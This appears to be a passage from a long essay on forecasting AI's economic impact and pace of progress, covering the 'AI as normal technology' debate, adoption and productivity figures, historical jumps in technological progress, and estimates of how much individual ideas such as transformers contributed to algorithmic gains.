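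This undermines the argument that general AI will take decades to bring economic benefits because general-purpose technologies always have. Suppose that an industry needs 15 years to work out how to use a new technology, and another 15 to replace its buildings and agree on new rules. If general AI made the first stage ten times faster, the total would fall from 30 years to 16.5, but no further speedup of that stage could bring it below 15. So even an AI able to make every complementary invention would not transform the economy at once. The time saved would depend on how much of the delay comes from thinking rather than from construction, regulation and persuading people.

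It is also a mistake to treat the spread of AI as a sign that it is becoming general AI, because AI could spread as widely as electricity did and still be a set of limited but useful tools. A technology can be highly capable long before it has much economic effect, as electric motors were in 1900, so sceptics are wrong when they sometimes argue that AI cannot be close to human abilities because it has barely affected productivity.

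Companies can also make the mistake of expecting today's AI to have the advantages of general AI. GPT-6 Astra can write much of the software a business needs, but people still have to work out how the business should use it.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor have made the most detailed case that AI will follow the path of earlier general-purpose technologies. They call AI a "normal" technology, a term they also apply to electricity and the internet, so it does not mean unimportant. They divide progress into four stages and argue that something limits the speed of each.

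| Stage | What happens | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods, such as language models | The cost of computation, and researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products, such as an AI code editor | Unreliable results, and knowledge that organisations have never written down |
| Adoption | People and firms decide to use the products | The time it takes to learn new skills and change habits |
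| Diffusion | Use spreads through society | Reorganising firms, and changing laws and social norms |

Safety concerns slow the later stages further, and hospitals have good reason to be cautious. Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which can't help warn a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the condition.

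Narayanan and Kapoor describe the history of AI methods as a ladder of generality. Each rung reduces the effort needed to get a computer to do a new task and increases the number of tasks that people can give it. Operators of ENIAC, a 1946 computer, had to rewire it for even a slightly different calculation. Later computers stored their instructions, so a programmer only had to write new ones. With machine learning, programmers could supply examples instead of devising the logic themselves. With a language model, someone who wants a translation can ask for it.

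Narayanan and Kapoor think that even a fully general AI method would need further development before it could do a particular job. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed more realistic practice, but this took more than two decades because a car that makes mistakes on a real road can kill someone. They also point out that a social media company's recommendation system can need around a million lines of ordinary code besides the model that learns what people like. The next step toward general AI can also be further away than it looks, because what sounds like one problem, such as learning from few examples, may have no single solution that works everywhere.

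They also doubt that there will be a moment when AI can suddenly do all valuable work. When machines take over a task, it becomes cheap and people move to other tasks, so the list of economically valuable tasks keeps changing. This is a reasonable objection to definitions based on economic value, but a weaker one to a definition based on what people can do or learn, because that would include the new tasks as well.

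### Clarifications since 2025

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect AI's effects to come slowly even if models improve rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of their argument. They were replying to the many readers who thought they were predicting a slowdown in AI research. Their central claim, which they describe as very weak and almost a tautology, is that benefits and risks come from using AI, not from developing it, and that there are many steps between development and use.

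The weak claim is easy to accept, but it doesn't imply that the steps will take decades. To show that they will, Narayanan and Kapoor need evidence about how long each step takes and whether better AI could shorten it. They argue that many of the limits lie outside the technology. Air traffic controllers, for example, still use equipment from the middle of the twentieth century, though its drawbacks are obvious. They also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that weren't holding it up. If drafting takes a fifth of the time needed to complete a contract, and waiting for approvals takes the rest, an AI that drafts instantly shortens the process by only 20%.

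For the same reason, they don't expect AI that improves its own design to escape these limits, though they admit they are more likely to be wrong if such improvement happens. Narayanan went a little further in his July 2026 talk, saying that people should take self-improvement seriously, but that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation that will study self-improvement, the pace of diffusion and the bottlenecks (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They now call advanced AI a "transformative general-purpose technology", which puts more emphasis than "normal" did on how large they expect its effects to be.

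### Replies to the normal-technology view

The blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI will be able to do everything a person can do, but better. If it will, there will almost by definition be no jobs left for humans. Theahura proposes that companies can get AI to that point by paying enough people to record themselves doing a task, then adding the recordings to the next round of training.

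This is right about the eventual outcome, since no earlier technology could have taken over every kind of work. But the dispute about speed would remain, because even a perfect worker needs permission, equipment and customers. Training AI to copy recorded work also suits established tasks better than complementary inventions. In 1900 nobody could have recorded people running a factory with a motor on every machine, because no one yet knew how to do it. An AI would have to invent that arrangement, which is possible but requires a different ability from copying.

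*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the word "normal". When machines replaced muscle power, people turned to work that used their brains, and it is unclear what they would turn to if machines replaced brain power too. The post suggests that Narayanan may be describing a gradual path to something like general AI over a few decades. If so, he is predicting an abnormal result that arrives at a normal speed, and electricity would be a useful guide to the next ten or twenty years but a poor guide to the eventual outcome.

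The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of the economic argument. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's summary, he observed in May 2026 that unemployment was below 5% and that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation. He thinks the dangers are different because new abilities, such as skill at hacking, can emerge that even the developers did not expect. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They accept that slow diffusion offers little protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before using a new model, so they rely on strengthening society's defences instead.

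Another reply is that AI has begun to do the work that was supposed to slow it down. The million lines of code behind a recommendation system were a serious obstacle when people had to write them, but AI agents can now rewrite very large programs within weeks. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an entire operating system for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues pointed out that the "single prompt" behind it was thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the code, so nobody could check how much the agents had copied. But they accepted that agents can now work on some kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. Software is the complementary invention that AI can most easily supply, and the original essay has held up poorly on this point. It has held up better on the need to reorganise institutions, where much less has changed.

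### Many users, small measured effects

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. No earlier general-purpose technology reached so many people so soon after it went on sale, but most of these users already owned the phone or computer they needed, whereas households that wanted electric light had to wait for a cable.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that having access to AI, or trying it, is very different from using it well. Almost a year after OpenAI added models that reason at length to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey said they used AI, but only about 12% used it to help with diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel (2026) similarly finds the adoption of generative AI so ordinary that it is boring.

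Time spent using AI is a better measure of adoption than the number of users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but workers used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The same researchers estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that each hour of work with AI was about 25% more productive. At that rate, workers would have to use AI for 40% of their hours to raise productivity by 10%. Use has grown since, but in mid-2026 Carollo and colleagues found that most firms still used AI lightly or not at all.

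Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that investment in American data centres and their power supply will average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. That would be a larger share of GDP than in the country's canal, railway, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms.

Yet the effect on GDP so far is small. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without the extra investment in data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which does not add to American GDP. The extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom.

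These figures show the effect of companies spending heavily on buildings and computers, not how useful AI is. The effect would be much the same if the computers did nothing. Furman left productivity out of the calculation. He thinks AI has begun to raise it, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the more optimistic view that the United States has entered the "harvest phase" of a J-curve, after productivity growth doubled in 2025. The J-curve is a theory about why productivity seems to dip before it rises. A company that retrains its staff and redesigns its work is making an investment, but official statistics record mostly the cost. When the new methods start to produce results, measured productivity rises quickly. Carollo and colleagues doubt that this explains the recent figures, because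 most of the improvement in American productivity seems to have begun before generative AI spread.

Small effects are therefore weak evidence for either side, because one would expect them both in the early years of a general-purpose technology and from a technology that will never do much for productivity. A more informative study would compare companies that have reorganised around AI with similar companies that have only bought it. If the reorganised companies did much better, AI would be following the same course as the electric motor.

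### When a general-purpose technology breaks up

A general-purpose technology can stop being general-purpose. For decades, most computer users bought the same kind of processor, the CPU, which can run any program. Sales paid for research, which led to better processors and attracted more buyers. Thompson and Spanuth argue that this cycle has begun to reverse and that computing is splitting up as a result.

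Then progress slowed. Performance per dollar had once improved by 48% a year, enough to multiply it by 50 in a decade. From 2008 to 2013 it improved by 8% a year, which only doubles it in a decade. Customers had less reason to upgrade, while the cost of building a leading chip factory kept rising by 11% a year. The number of companies making the most advanced chips fell from 25 in 2002–03 to four by 2014–16.

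Slower progress in universal chips made specialised chips more attractive. If a specialised chip starts out *k* times as fast as a universal one, and universal chips improve by a fraction *r* each year, they catch up after ln *k* / ln(1 + *r*) years. With *k* = 2, catching up takes 1.8 years if universal chips improve by 48% a year and nine years if they improve by 8%. Since designing a specialised chip can cost tens of millions of dollars, a lead of less than two years was rarely worth paying for. Thompson and Spanuth calculate that the slowdown reduced the number of specialised chips a company had to make to justify the cost from about a million to 81,000.

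They expect computing to divide into a fast lane and a slow lane. Deep learning is in the fast lane because it suits graphics processors and has a huge market. In 2017 the chip maker Nvidia estimated that AlexNet ran at least 35 times faster on its graphics processors than on a CPU. Programs that gain little from specialized hardware, or have too few users to pay for it, must stay on universal processors, which now improve slowly.

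General AI models benefit from a cycle much like the one that once drove the CPU, in which customers' payments help fund better models, which attract more customers. If general models really become three times more efficient each year, a specialised system that is twice as efficient as they are loses its lead in under eight months unless its makers keep updating it. If progress slowed to 8% a year, the lead would last nine years, and many more companies would find a specialised system worth building. A widespread move away from general models could therefore be a sign that their progress had slowed, and the lost revenue might slow it further.

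## How often past technologies advanced in jumps

A technology that takes decades to spread can still arrive suddenly. Before 1858, a message from New York to London took over a week by ship. That year, the first transatlantic telegraph cable carried 98 words in 16 hours. People who expect general AI to arrive abruptly often have cases like this in mind, but those who expect it to arrive gradually think such cases are rare.

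### The search for jumps

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, tried to find out how common jumps in technological progress are. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it updated until 2020, covers 38 trends in 21 areas, including ship sizes, book prices and the brightness of lamps. The researchers asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises (AI Impacts, 2019). They found about ninety candidates, many of which they never finished investigating.

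They measured each jump by how early it came:

years of discontinuity = (new record − last record) ÷ earlier progress per year − years since the last record.

Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when they are cold enough, are a simple example. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year from 1911 to 1986, when it reached 35 K. In 1987 a new ceramic, YBCO, reached 93 K. The extra 58 K was worth about 141 years of earlier progress, and subtracting the one year that had passed gives a discontinuity of 140 years. Because the formula subtracts elapsed time, a field that makes no progress for a century and then catches up to its earlier trend all at once has no discontinuity.

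The researchers called a jump "large" if it was worth at least a hundred years, and "robust" if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the break to be obvious. Ten events passed both tests:

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, 1850s | Ship size | About 400 |
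| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | About 7,000 |
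| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBCO, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump, but these jumps supplied only 14% of the total progress in an average trend. The investigation found no jump equal to even ten years of progress from AlexNet or in the strength of chess programs.

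The 32% is at best a loose upper bound on how common large jumps are, because the researchers chose trends that they suspected of having them. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports an average of about one large, robust jump per thousand years of each trend, or about a 1% chance per decade. That rate may be too low for a modern field, because most of the jumps came after 1800 and some of the trends go back thousands of years.

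Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, wanted a less selective sample and took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, including aviation, radar, candles, roller coasters and perpetual motion machines. Sempere relied mostly on personal judgement and each technology's Wikipedia article, and posted the results in a comment on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a debate about how abruptly AI will advance. Nineteen technologies plausibly had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. Sempere called 12 of the jumps "big", which is 24% of the sample, and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would lower the figure to 8%.

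Other readers disputed some of the ratings. Sempere thought the most likely jump in the history of transistors was the MOSFET, the type that made modern chips possible. But it was at first slower and less reliable than the type it later replaced, and computation per dollar kept growing at about the same rate when it appeared in 1959. The survey also covers jumps at any time in a technology's history. A jump at the particular moment when AI becomes general is much less likely, so 24% is too high a starting estimate for it.

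### What usually happens around a breakthrough

Rick Korzekwa, a physicist who worked on AI Impacts' investigation, noticed four patterns while studying these cases. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022), he offers them as impressions and thinks there is about a 50% chance that at least one is mostly wrong.

The first version of a technology is usually terrible. The first steam-powered ship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first laser made a spot too dim to photograph for publication. Korzekwa explains this by saying that inventors can reach a milestone more easily if they ignore everything else. For example, John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop transatlantic flight in a bomber modified for range, took the shortest reasonable route and crash-landed in Ireland. Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception. The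 Manhattan Project had to produce a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from very scarce materials, so its engineers solved many practical problems before they tested anything.

Progress often speeds up after a breakthrough. The brightness of the most intense artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, but about every six months for more than 15 years after the laser appeared in 1960. The main counterexample is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling at a steady rate through several changes in the underlying technology. Grace's figures partly support the pattern. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. A jump may therefore be a warning that more fast progress is coming.

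Breakthroughs also tend to follow a period of rapid progress. Before penicillin, doctors already had a syphilis drug so much better than its predecessors that people called it the "magic bullet". AI Impacts found no discontinuity in American syphilis deaths when penicillin arrived. Korzekwa had trouble thinking of a clear counterexample. Superconductors may be one, since a single straight line fits their progress from 1911 until the new ceramics appeared in 1986.

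Experts usually disagree about what will work until someone makes it work. Some Manhattan Project scientists expected the first bomb to fail completely, and few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to succeed. But the teams competing to fly across the Atlantic don't seem to have disagreed about anything fundamental.

All of these patterns come from a biased sample. Most of the technologies were candidates for discontinuities and had a recognisable first version. General AI may not have one if existing systems become able to do more and more.

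### Language models since 2018

Korzekwa also describes how AI would develop if it followed these patterns. Important new methods would first appear in poor systems, which would then improve very quickly. Progress would probably speed up before each breakthrough, perhaps because of work on other kinds of AI. Researchers would argue about whether a method could work until someone demonstrated it. But the first version might be powerful or dangerous if, for example, a government spent billions of dollars on it.

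Language models fit the first pattern well. OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018 and spent more than four years improving on it before releasing ChatGPT, the first version that huge numbers of people used. New abilities have also often started out weak. For example, models went from failing ARC-AGI-3 to nearly perfect scores within six months.

Whether progress sped up depends on the measure. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2 had a year earlier. But its error in predicting text fell roughly as much as the scaling trend implied. By that measure, language models look more like Moore's law than like lasers, although GPT-3 could do many things that GPT-2 couldn't.

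The other two predictions have held up. AlexNet and AlphaGo came before the first GPT model, and neither was a language model, so the rapid progress beforehand was partly in other kinds of AI. Researchers also disagreed about the method, and most of those who answered AAAI's question in 2025 still doubted that scaling would be enough for AGI. This disagreement may last longer than Korzekwa's pattern suggests. Alcock and Brown had clearly crossed the Atlantic once they were in Ireland, but researchers who define AGI differently can disagree about whether the same system qualifies.

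AI companies now spend enough money for Korzekwa's exception to matter. A developer paying for a huge training run has a strong reason to get it right the first time, as the bomb's designers did. But a small language model still works, though less well than a large one, whereas a nuclear chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. Developers can therefore learn from cheap experiments, and the public can use weaker models while companies build stronger ones. This makes weaker versions more likely to come before general AI than they were to come before the bomb.

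### Whether a smooth measure can always be found

Critics object that these histories prove little, because with enough hindsight any invention can be made to look gradual on some measure. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, attributes a version of this objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could advance very abruptly. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a paper in a minor journal, but its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. Progress is steady on this measure, but nobody knew in advance to use it.

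In several of AI Impacts' cases, the size of the jump depends on the choice of measure or the assumed shape of the earlier trend. The 1858 telegraph was a jump of over two thousand years for a 140-character message, but a ship would have delivered anything longer than about 1,400 words sooner. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if ship sizes had been growing by a steady percentage, but only 11 to 13 years early if their growth was accelerating, as the data for warships suggests.

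AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* gives a jump of about a thousand years to the argon flash of 1943, which used explosives to make argon gas glow, though the researchers did not count this jump as robust. They found no jump of even ten years for the laser, partly because they compared it with a much steeper trend, starting from the arc lamps of 1936. Compared with the slow progress of earlier centuries, the laser would also have been an enormous jump.

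Nuclear weapons are the most important disputed case. Grace (2015) notes in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that nobody in 1940 had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective, and by 1960 about 5 million times. But AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* finds no clear improvement in cost. In 2014 dollars, an early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 including development, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,500.

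Energy per dollar may not be the right measure either. Militaries care about the cost of destroying a target, and one aircraft with a nuclear bomb could replace a large fleet. Grace (2015) makes this point herself in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* and suggests that the full cost of using the weapons might have changed more abruptly than the cost of the explosive.

AI Impacts used roughly the same method for every trend and still found jumps equal to hundreds or thousands of years of progress, so hindsight does not make every invention look smooth. Grace also suggests that progress is smoother on measures people care about more, because they work harder to find every small improvement. This hypothesis could be tested on new cases.

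The investigation's data gives this hypothesis some support. Of the 88 jumps worth ten years or more, robust or not, 73 were in the 16 trends that AI Impacts called "product features", such as the size of ships, which were desirable but not the main point of the product. The six trends closer to a product's main purpose, such as how well a treatment cured syphilis, had only two jumps in total, neither large. Six trends are too few to settle the matter, but they are a reason to look at how well AI does useful work and not only at its score on one test.

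### Whether physics would have been a better guide

Another objection is that the record of explosives was the wrong thing to study. A forecaster in 1939 who knew some physics could have ignored gunpowder and TNT and looked at atoms. Splitting one uranium nucleus releases about 200 million electronvolts of energy, while a molecule of TNT, which has a similar mass, releases about 10 electronvolts. A kilogram of uranium can therefore release roughly 20 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT, a ratio the forecaster could not have predicted from the history of explosives.

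This is a strong argument about nuclear weapons, and some people who expect gradual progress in AI accept it. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano writes that there are only a few kinds of stored energy in nature, with a huge gap between chemical and nuclear energy. A chain reaction also leaves little room for a cheap, weak version of the bomb. He thinks these facts make the case for a jump much stronger for nuclear weapons than for any other technology.

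However, people could use physics to predict how powerful a bomb could be, but not whether or when anyone would build one. Grace points out that even physicists did not generally think such bombs were possible a few years before the first ones. Theory can also be wrong about what is possible. Until 1986, the leading theory of superconductivity seemed to rule out superconductors above about 30 K. Paul Chu (2026), in *Celebrating the 40th Anniversary of HTS*, recalls that the discovery of superconductivity at 93 K went "against all theoretical predictions".

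AI forecasters have no accepted theory, comparable to physicists' knowledge of the energy in a uranium nucleus, for predicting how capable a given system could become or whether some method would be much better than today's. According to a comment on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, the first nuclear weapons worked so well because this kind of knowledge was available, while the first steam engines were so inefficient because they came long before Carnot's theory. If so, general AI built largely by trial and error should begin more like the steam engine, far below its limits. But without a theory, nobody can rule out a sudden discovery like that of the superconductor YBCO.

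Past trends can also predict a jump if forecasters look at the right ones. In 1909 the fastest ocean liners averaged about 30 miles an hour, roughly the top speed of the Wright brothers' first aeroplane in 1903. Planes then became steadily faster, but none could cross the Atlantic nonstop until its range reached about 1,600 miles. When Alcock and Brown made the crossing, they averaged 106 knots (about 122 miles an hour), according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel*, about four times as fast as the best liner. The transatlantic record jumped because years of gradual gains in aeroplane speed didn't affect it until a plane could fly that far. Someone who plotted the range of planes as well as the speed of ships could have predicted the jump.

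### What a fair comparison would require

People who choose their own past cases can reach almost any conclusion. Alexander calls this "reference class tennis": one side says AI will be slow because the Industrial Revolution was slow, the other says it will be fast because nuclear bombs were, and the exchange continues until the comparisons become absurd. In the debate he describes, Yudkowsky preferred Bitcoin, nuclear weapons and the Wright brothers, while Christiano preferred ships, chess programs and the growth of the world economy. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that many disputes about AI's future are really philosophical disagreements about the history of technology.

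Yudkowsky's other main example is the evolution of humans from ape ancestors, which produced language, science and spaceships after hundreds of millions of years of slower change. *If AI is normal technology history is not reassuring* also asks whether AI belongs with technological revolutions or with the emergence of a new, smarter species. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting apes for their ability to invent technology, so a small change could suddenly make them much better at it. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful, and should find most such improvements as soon as they become available. Yudkowsky answers that human brains evolved for simpler tasks, such as making hand axes, but were still general enough for nuclear engineering. Christiano's reply is a good reason not to expect AI to repeat the pace of evolution, but Yudkowsky is right that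 a system can gain abilities its makers weren't aiming for.

A fairer comparison would use cases chosen before anyone knew whether they had jumps, as Sempere roughly did, and a measure chosen before anyone saw the graph. The right measure depends on the question. For someone worried about cyberattacks, it would be how well an AI can break into computers, and for an employer, it would be what it costs to get a job done reliably. The comparison should also cover the right period, because a jump in a field's first years is weak evidence about whether one will come seventy years later.

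Past jumps are better evidence about AI if their causes are also present in AI. The Paris Gun seems to have reached its record height because the German army wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, which few people had wanted to do before. Charles Townes, one of the laser's inventors, thought someone could have built a laser as early as 1930, but hardly anyone was looking for one. This kind of neglect is less likely in AI, where companies are spending enormous sums to make their models more capable, though it could still apply to methods they have stopped exploring.

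A threshold like the one for transatlantic flight is more plausible. Suppose a job has 100 steps and an AI fails if it gets any of them wrong. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it finishes fewer than 1% of jobs. At 99% it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. An employer might see a useless system become a good worker within a year or two, even though its error rate per step fell steadily. But real jobs vary in length and in how easily a worker can correct mistakes, so AI would cross this threshold at different times in different jobs, and its progress would look smoother across the whole economy than in any one job.

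## Whether AI advances by many small steps or a few large ones

A field's performance can rise steadily even when most of the rise comes from one idea, because people may take years to exploit that idea fully. Steady progress so far therefore doesn't show how many big ideas general AI still needs. The economist Robin Hanson uses the word "lumpiness" for how much of a field's total progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. He thinks AI research is not very lumpy, which is part of his argument that human-level AI was at least a century away as of 2019.

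### Hanson's argument for small steps

Hanson's argument, as he gave it to AI Impacts in September 2019, goes roughly like this:

1. Most innovation consists of many small improvements, with an occasional larger one.
2. Citations have about the same spread in every academic field, so no field seems much lumpier than the rest.
3. AI's past advances fit this pattern.
4. Future progress in AI will probably resemble past progress in AI and computer science.
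5. So no single insight is likely to bring general AI.

Hanson supports the first premise with the example of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800. A graph of its speed or energy efficiency is not perfectly smooth, but the biggest jumps make up only a small part of the total rise. He adds that a big idea usually needs many small ones before it works. On the podcast Manifold, he described innovation as "a few elegant ideas and lots of messy details". *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to one of his essays, also quotes him as saying that the world economy has doubled at a fairly steady rate because single innovations are tiny compared with it. This is true, but the world economy is so large that an invention could transform a whole industry without showing up in the global growth rate.

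In AI, as in other fields, most papers get few citations, and the most-cited papers get a fairly small share of the total. This is weaker evidence for many small steps than it looks, because a paper that could not have been written without one earlier idea and draws only slightly on thirty others may cite each of them once. Citation counts can therefore understate how much a field depends on a few large advances. Hanson himself concedes that fields might differ in some more fundamental way that citations don't reflect.

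He accepted that AlphaGo was a lump, but thought it was no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing. Later, in *AI Architecture*, he called language models impressive, but no more so than the best new systems of each earlier decade had seemed at the time.

Lumpiness matters to a forecast because it affects the chance that general AI arrives much earlier or later than average. Suppose general AI is 200 years away on average. If it depends on one insight that could come at any time, the chance of getting it within 30 years is 1 − e^(−30/200), or about 14%. If it needs four such insights, one after another, each taking 50 years on average, the chance falls to 0.3%. With a hundred small steps, it is practically zero. If the average is instead 20 years, many small steps make general AI almost certain within 40.

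### Yudkowsky and the single algorithm

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued with Hanson about this in the late 2000s, when they wrote for the same blog. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights into intelligence could be enough for general AI, and that one project might then quickly pull far ahead of everyone else. Hanson gave that scenario some probability, but less than Yudkowsky did.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives several reasons to expect a jump, including a related argument that intelligence rests on one algorithm. People can discover a simple technology in a few steps, perhaps only one, and if it is also very valuable, each step brings enormous progress. Some reasons to think intelligence is simple are that evolution produced human intelligence fairly quickly and that the kinds of thinking Go requires might be enough for a large class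 of other intellectual tasks.

The researchers at AI Impacts were not convinced. They point out that people have invented many simple things, but large jumps are rare. Someone who replies that no earlier invention was as simple and valuable needs a strong reason to think intelligence is the exception. The researchers would accept the argument if such a reason emerged and if very simple inventions turned out to cause jumps more often than their research had suggested.

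They also note that deep learning might already be the right algorithm, and that researchers might lack only the hardware to run it at the necessary size. Progress would then probably be gradual. This is fairly close to what has happened with language models. A transformer that learns to predict the next word is simple to describe, yet its abilities grew over several years as developers paid for more computation. So Yudkowsky could be right that the core of intelligence is simple but wrong that general AI will arrive in a jump.

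Some of the other arguments in the review concern what happens when the first general AI appears:

- **Copying.** A developer who has one general AI can quickly run a huge number of copies. But the same is true of an audio player. New software usually replaces something slightly worse that people also had many copies of, so copying can enlarge a jump but not create one.
- **Starting high.** The first aeroplane couldn't fly far, but it was 40 feet wide, with no tiny flying machines before it. General AI might likewise begin at a high level on some measure nobody has tracked. AI Impacts replies that if the measure mattered, a sudden rise would also appear in a broader one, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.
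- **Uneven skills.** An AI that can replace a person must be good enough at everything the job requires, so it will be far better than people at some of it. By the time self-driving cars are safe everywhere, for example, they may notice bicycles much better than human drivers do. But people can usually adopt a new technology for part of a job first.

AI Impacts concluded that none of the arguments raised the chance of a large jump much above the low rate for technology in general, but it treated the question as open. Since then, experiments on language models have let researchers measure how much individual ideas contributed.

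### Measuring what each idea was worth

Researchers compare training methods by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the computation needed to reach the same performance. If an old method needs 100 units of computation and a new one needs 25, the gain is 4. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated from hundreds of published language models that better methods produced a total gain of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. A gain that large could come from dozens of small improvements or from a few big ones.

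In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out whether AI advances by many small steps or a few large ones. They began with ablation experiments, which change one part of a system at a time and measure the effect on performance. Using a small transformer, they tested changes such as different ways of marking word order and of rescaling the numbers inside the network. Most of these changes each saved less than half of the computation. Combined with the switch to a transformer from an LSTM, a recurrent network that many developers used before, they reduced the computation needed by a factor of only 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

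The total stayed below 100 even when Gundlach and colleagues included published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better data, so most of the 22,000 remained unexplained. They suspected that some ideas save more computation in large models than in small ones, a difference that an experiment on one small model can't detect.

They therefore trained transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and LSTMs of similar sizes. Part of a language model's error is unavoidable, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest fell with computation *C* roughly as *C*^(−0.093) for transformers and *C*^(−0.067) for LSTMs. To match a transformer trained with computation *C*, an LSTM needs computation proportional to *C*^(0.093/0.067), or about *C*^1.39, so the gain from switching to transformers grows as *C*^0.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's computation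 multiplies that gain by about 2.4. When the researchers undid several of the improvements made to transformers since 2017, the exponent barely changed, which suggests that those improvements help about as much at any size.

The other idea whose value depends on size concerns how to divide extra computation between a larger model and more data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to put most of it into larger models. Under their rule, a developer with ten times as much computation would train a model about 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much data. DeepMind researchers showed in 2022 that model and data should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this correction from published formulas instead of training new models.

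Extending these trends to the amount of computation that notable models used in 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360 since 2012:

| Change | Gain | Log₁₀ of gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because gains multiply, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each change's share doesn't depend on the order in which people made the changes. Without transformers, the total would fall from 3,360 to under 10, while without the changes in the third row it would fall only to about 1,300. The two changes that depend on size account for (2.55 + 0.57) ÷ 3.53, or 88%, of the logarithmic total.

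This looks like a serious problem for Hanson's view that AI is no exception. He told AI Impacts that he could change his mind about intelligence if he saw examples of large, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. The transformer, which was two years old at the time, may be such an innovation.

### What very small models cannot show

The figure of 352 is a projection, so small errors in the exponents can change it greatly. Even the largest experiments used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation in the 2023 models that the estimate describes, and nobody has trained an LSTM of that size. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, while keeping the measured results at the small end fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two large changes still accounted for most of the gain in every case, so the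 finding that progress was concentrated is more secure than the estimate of the gain's size.

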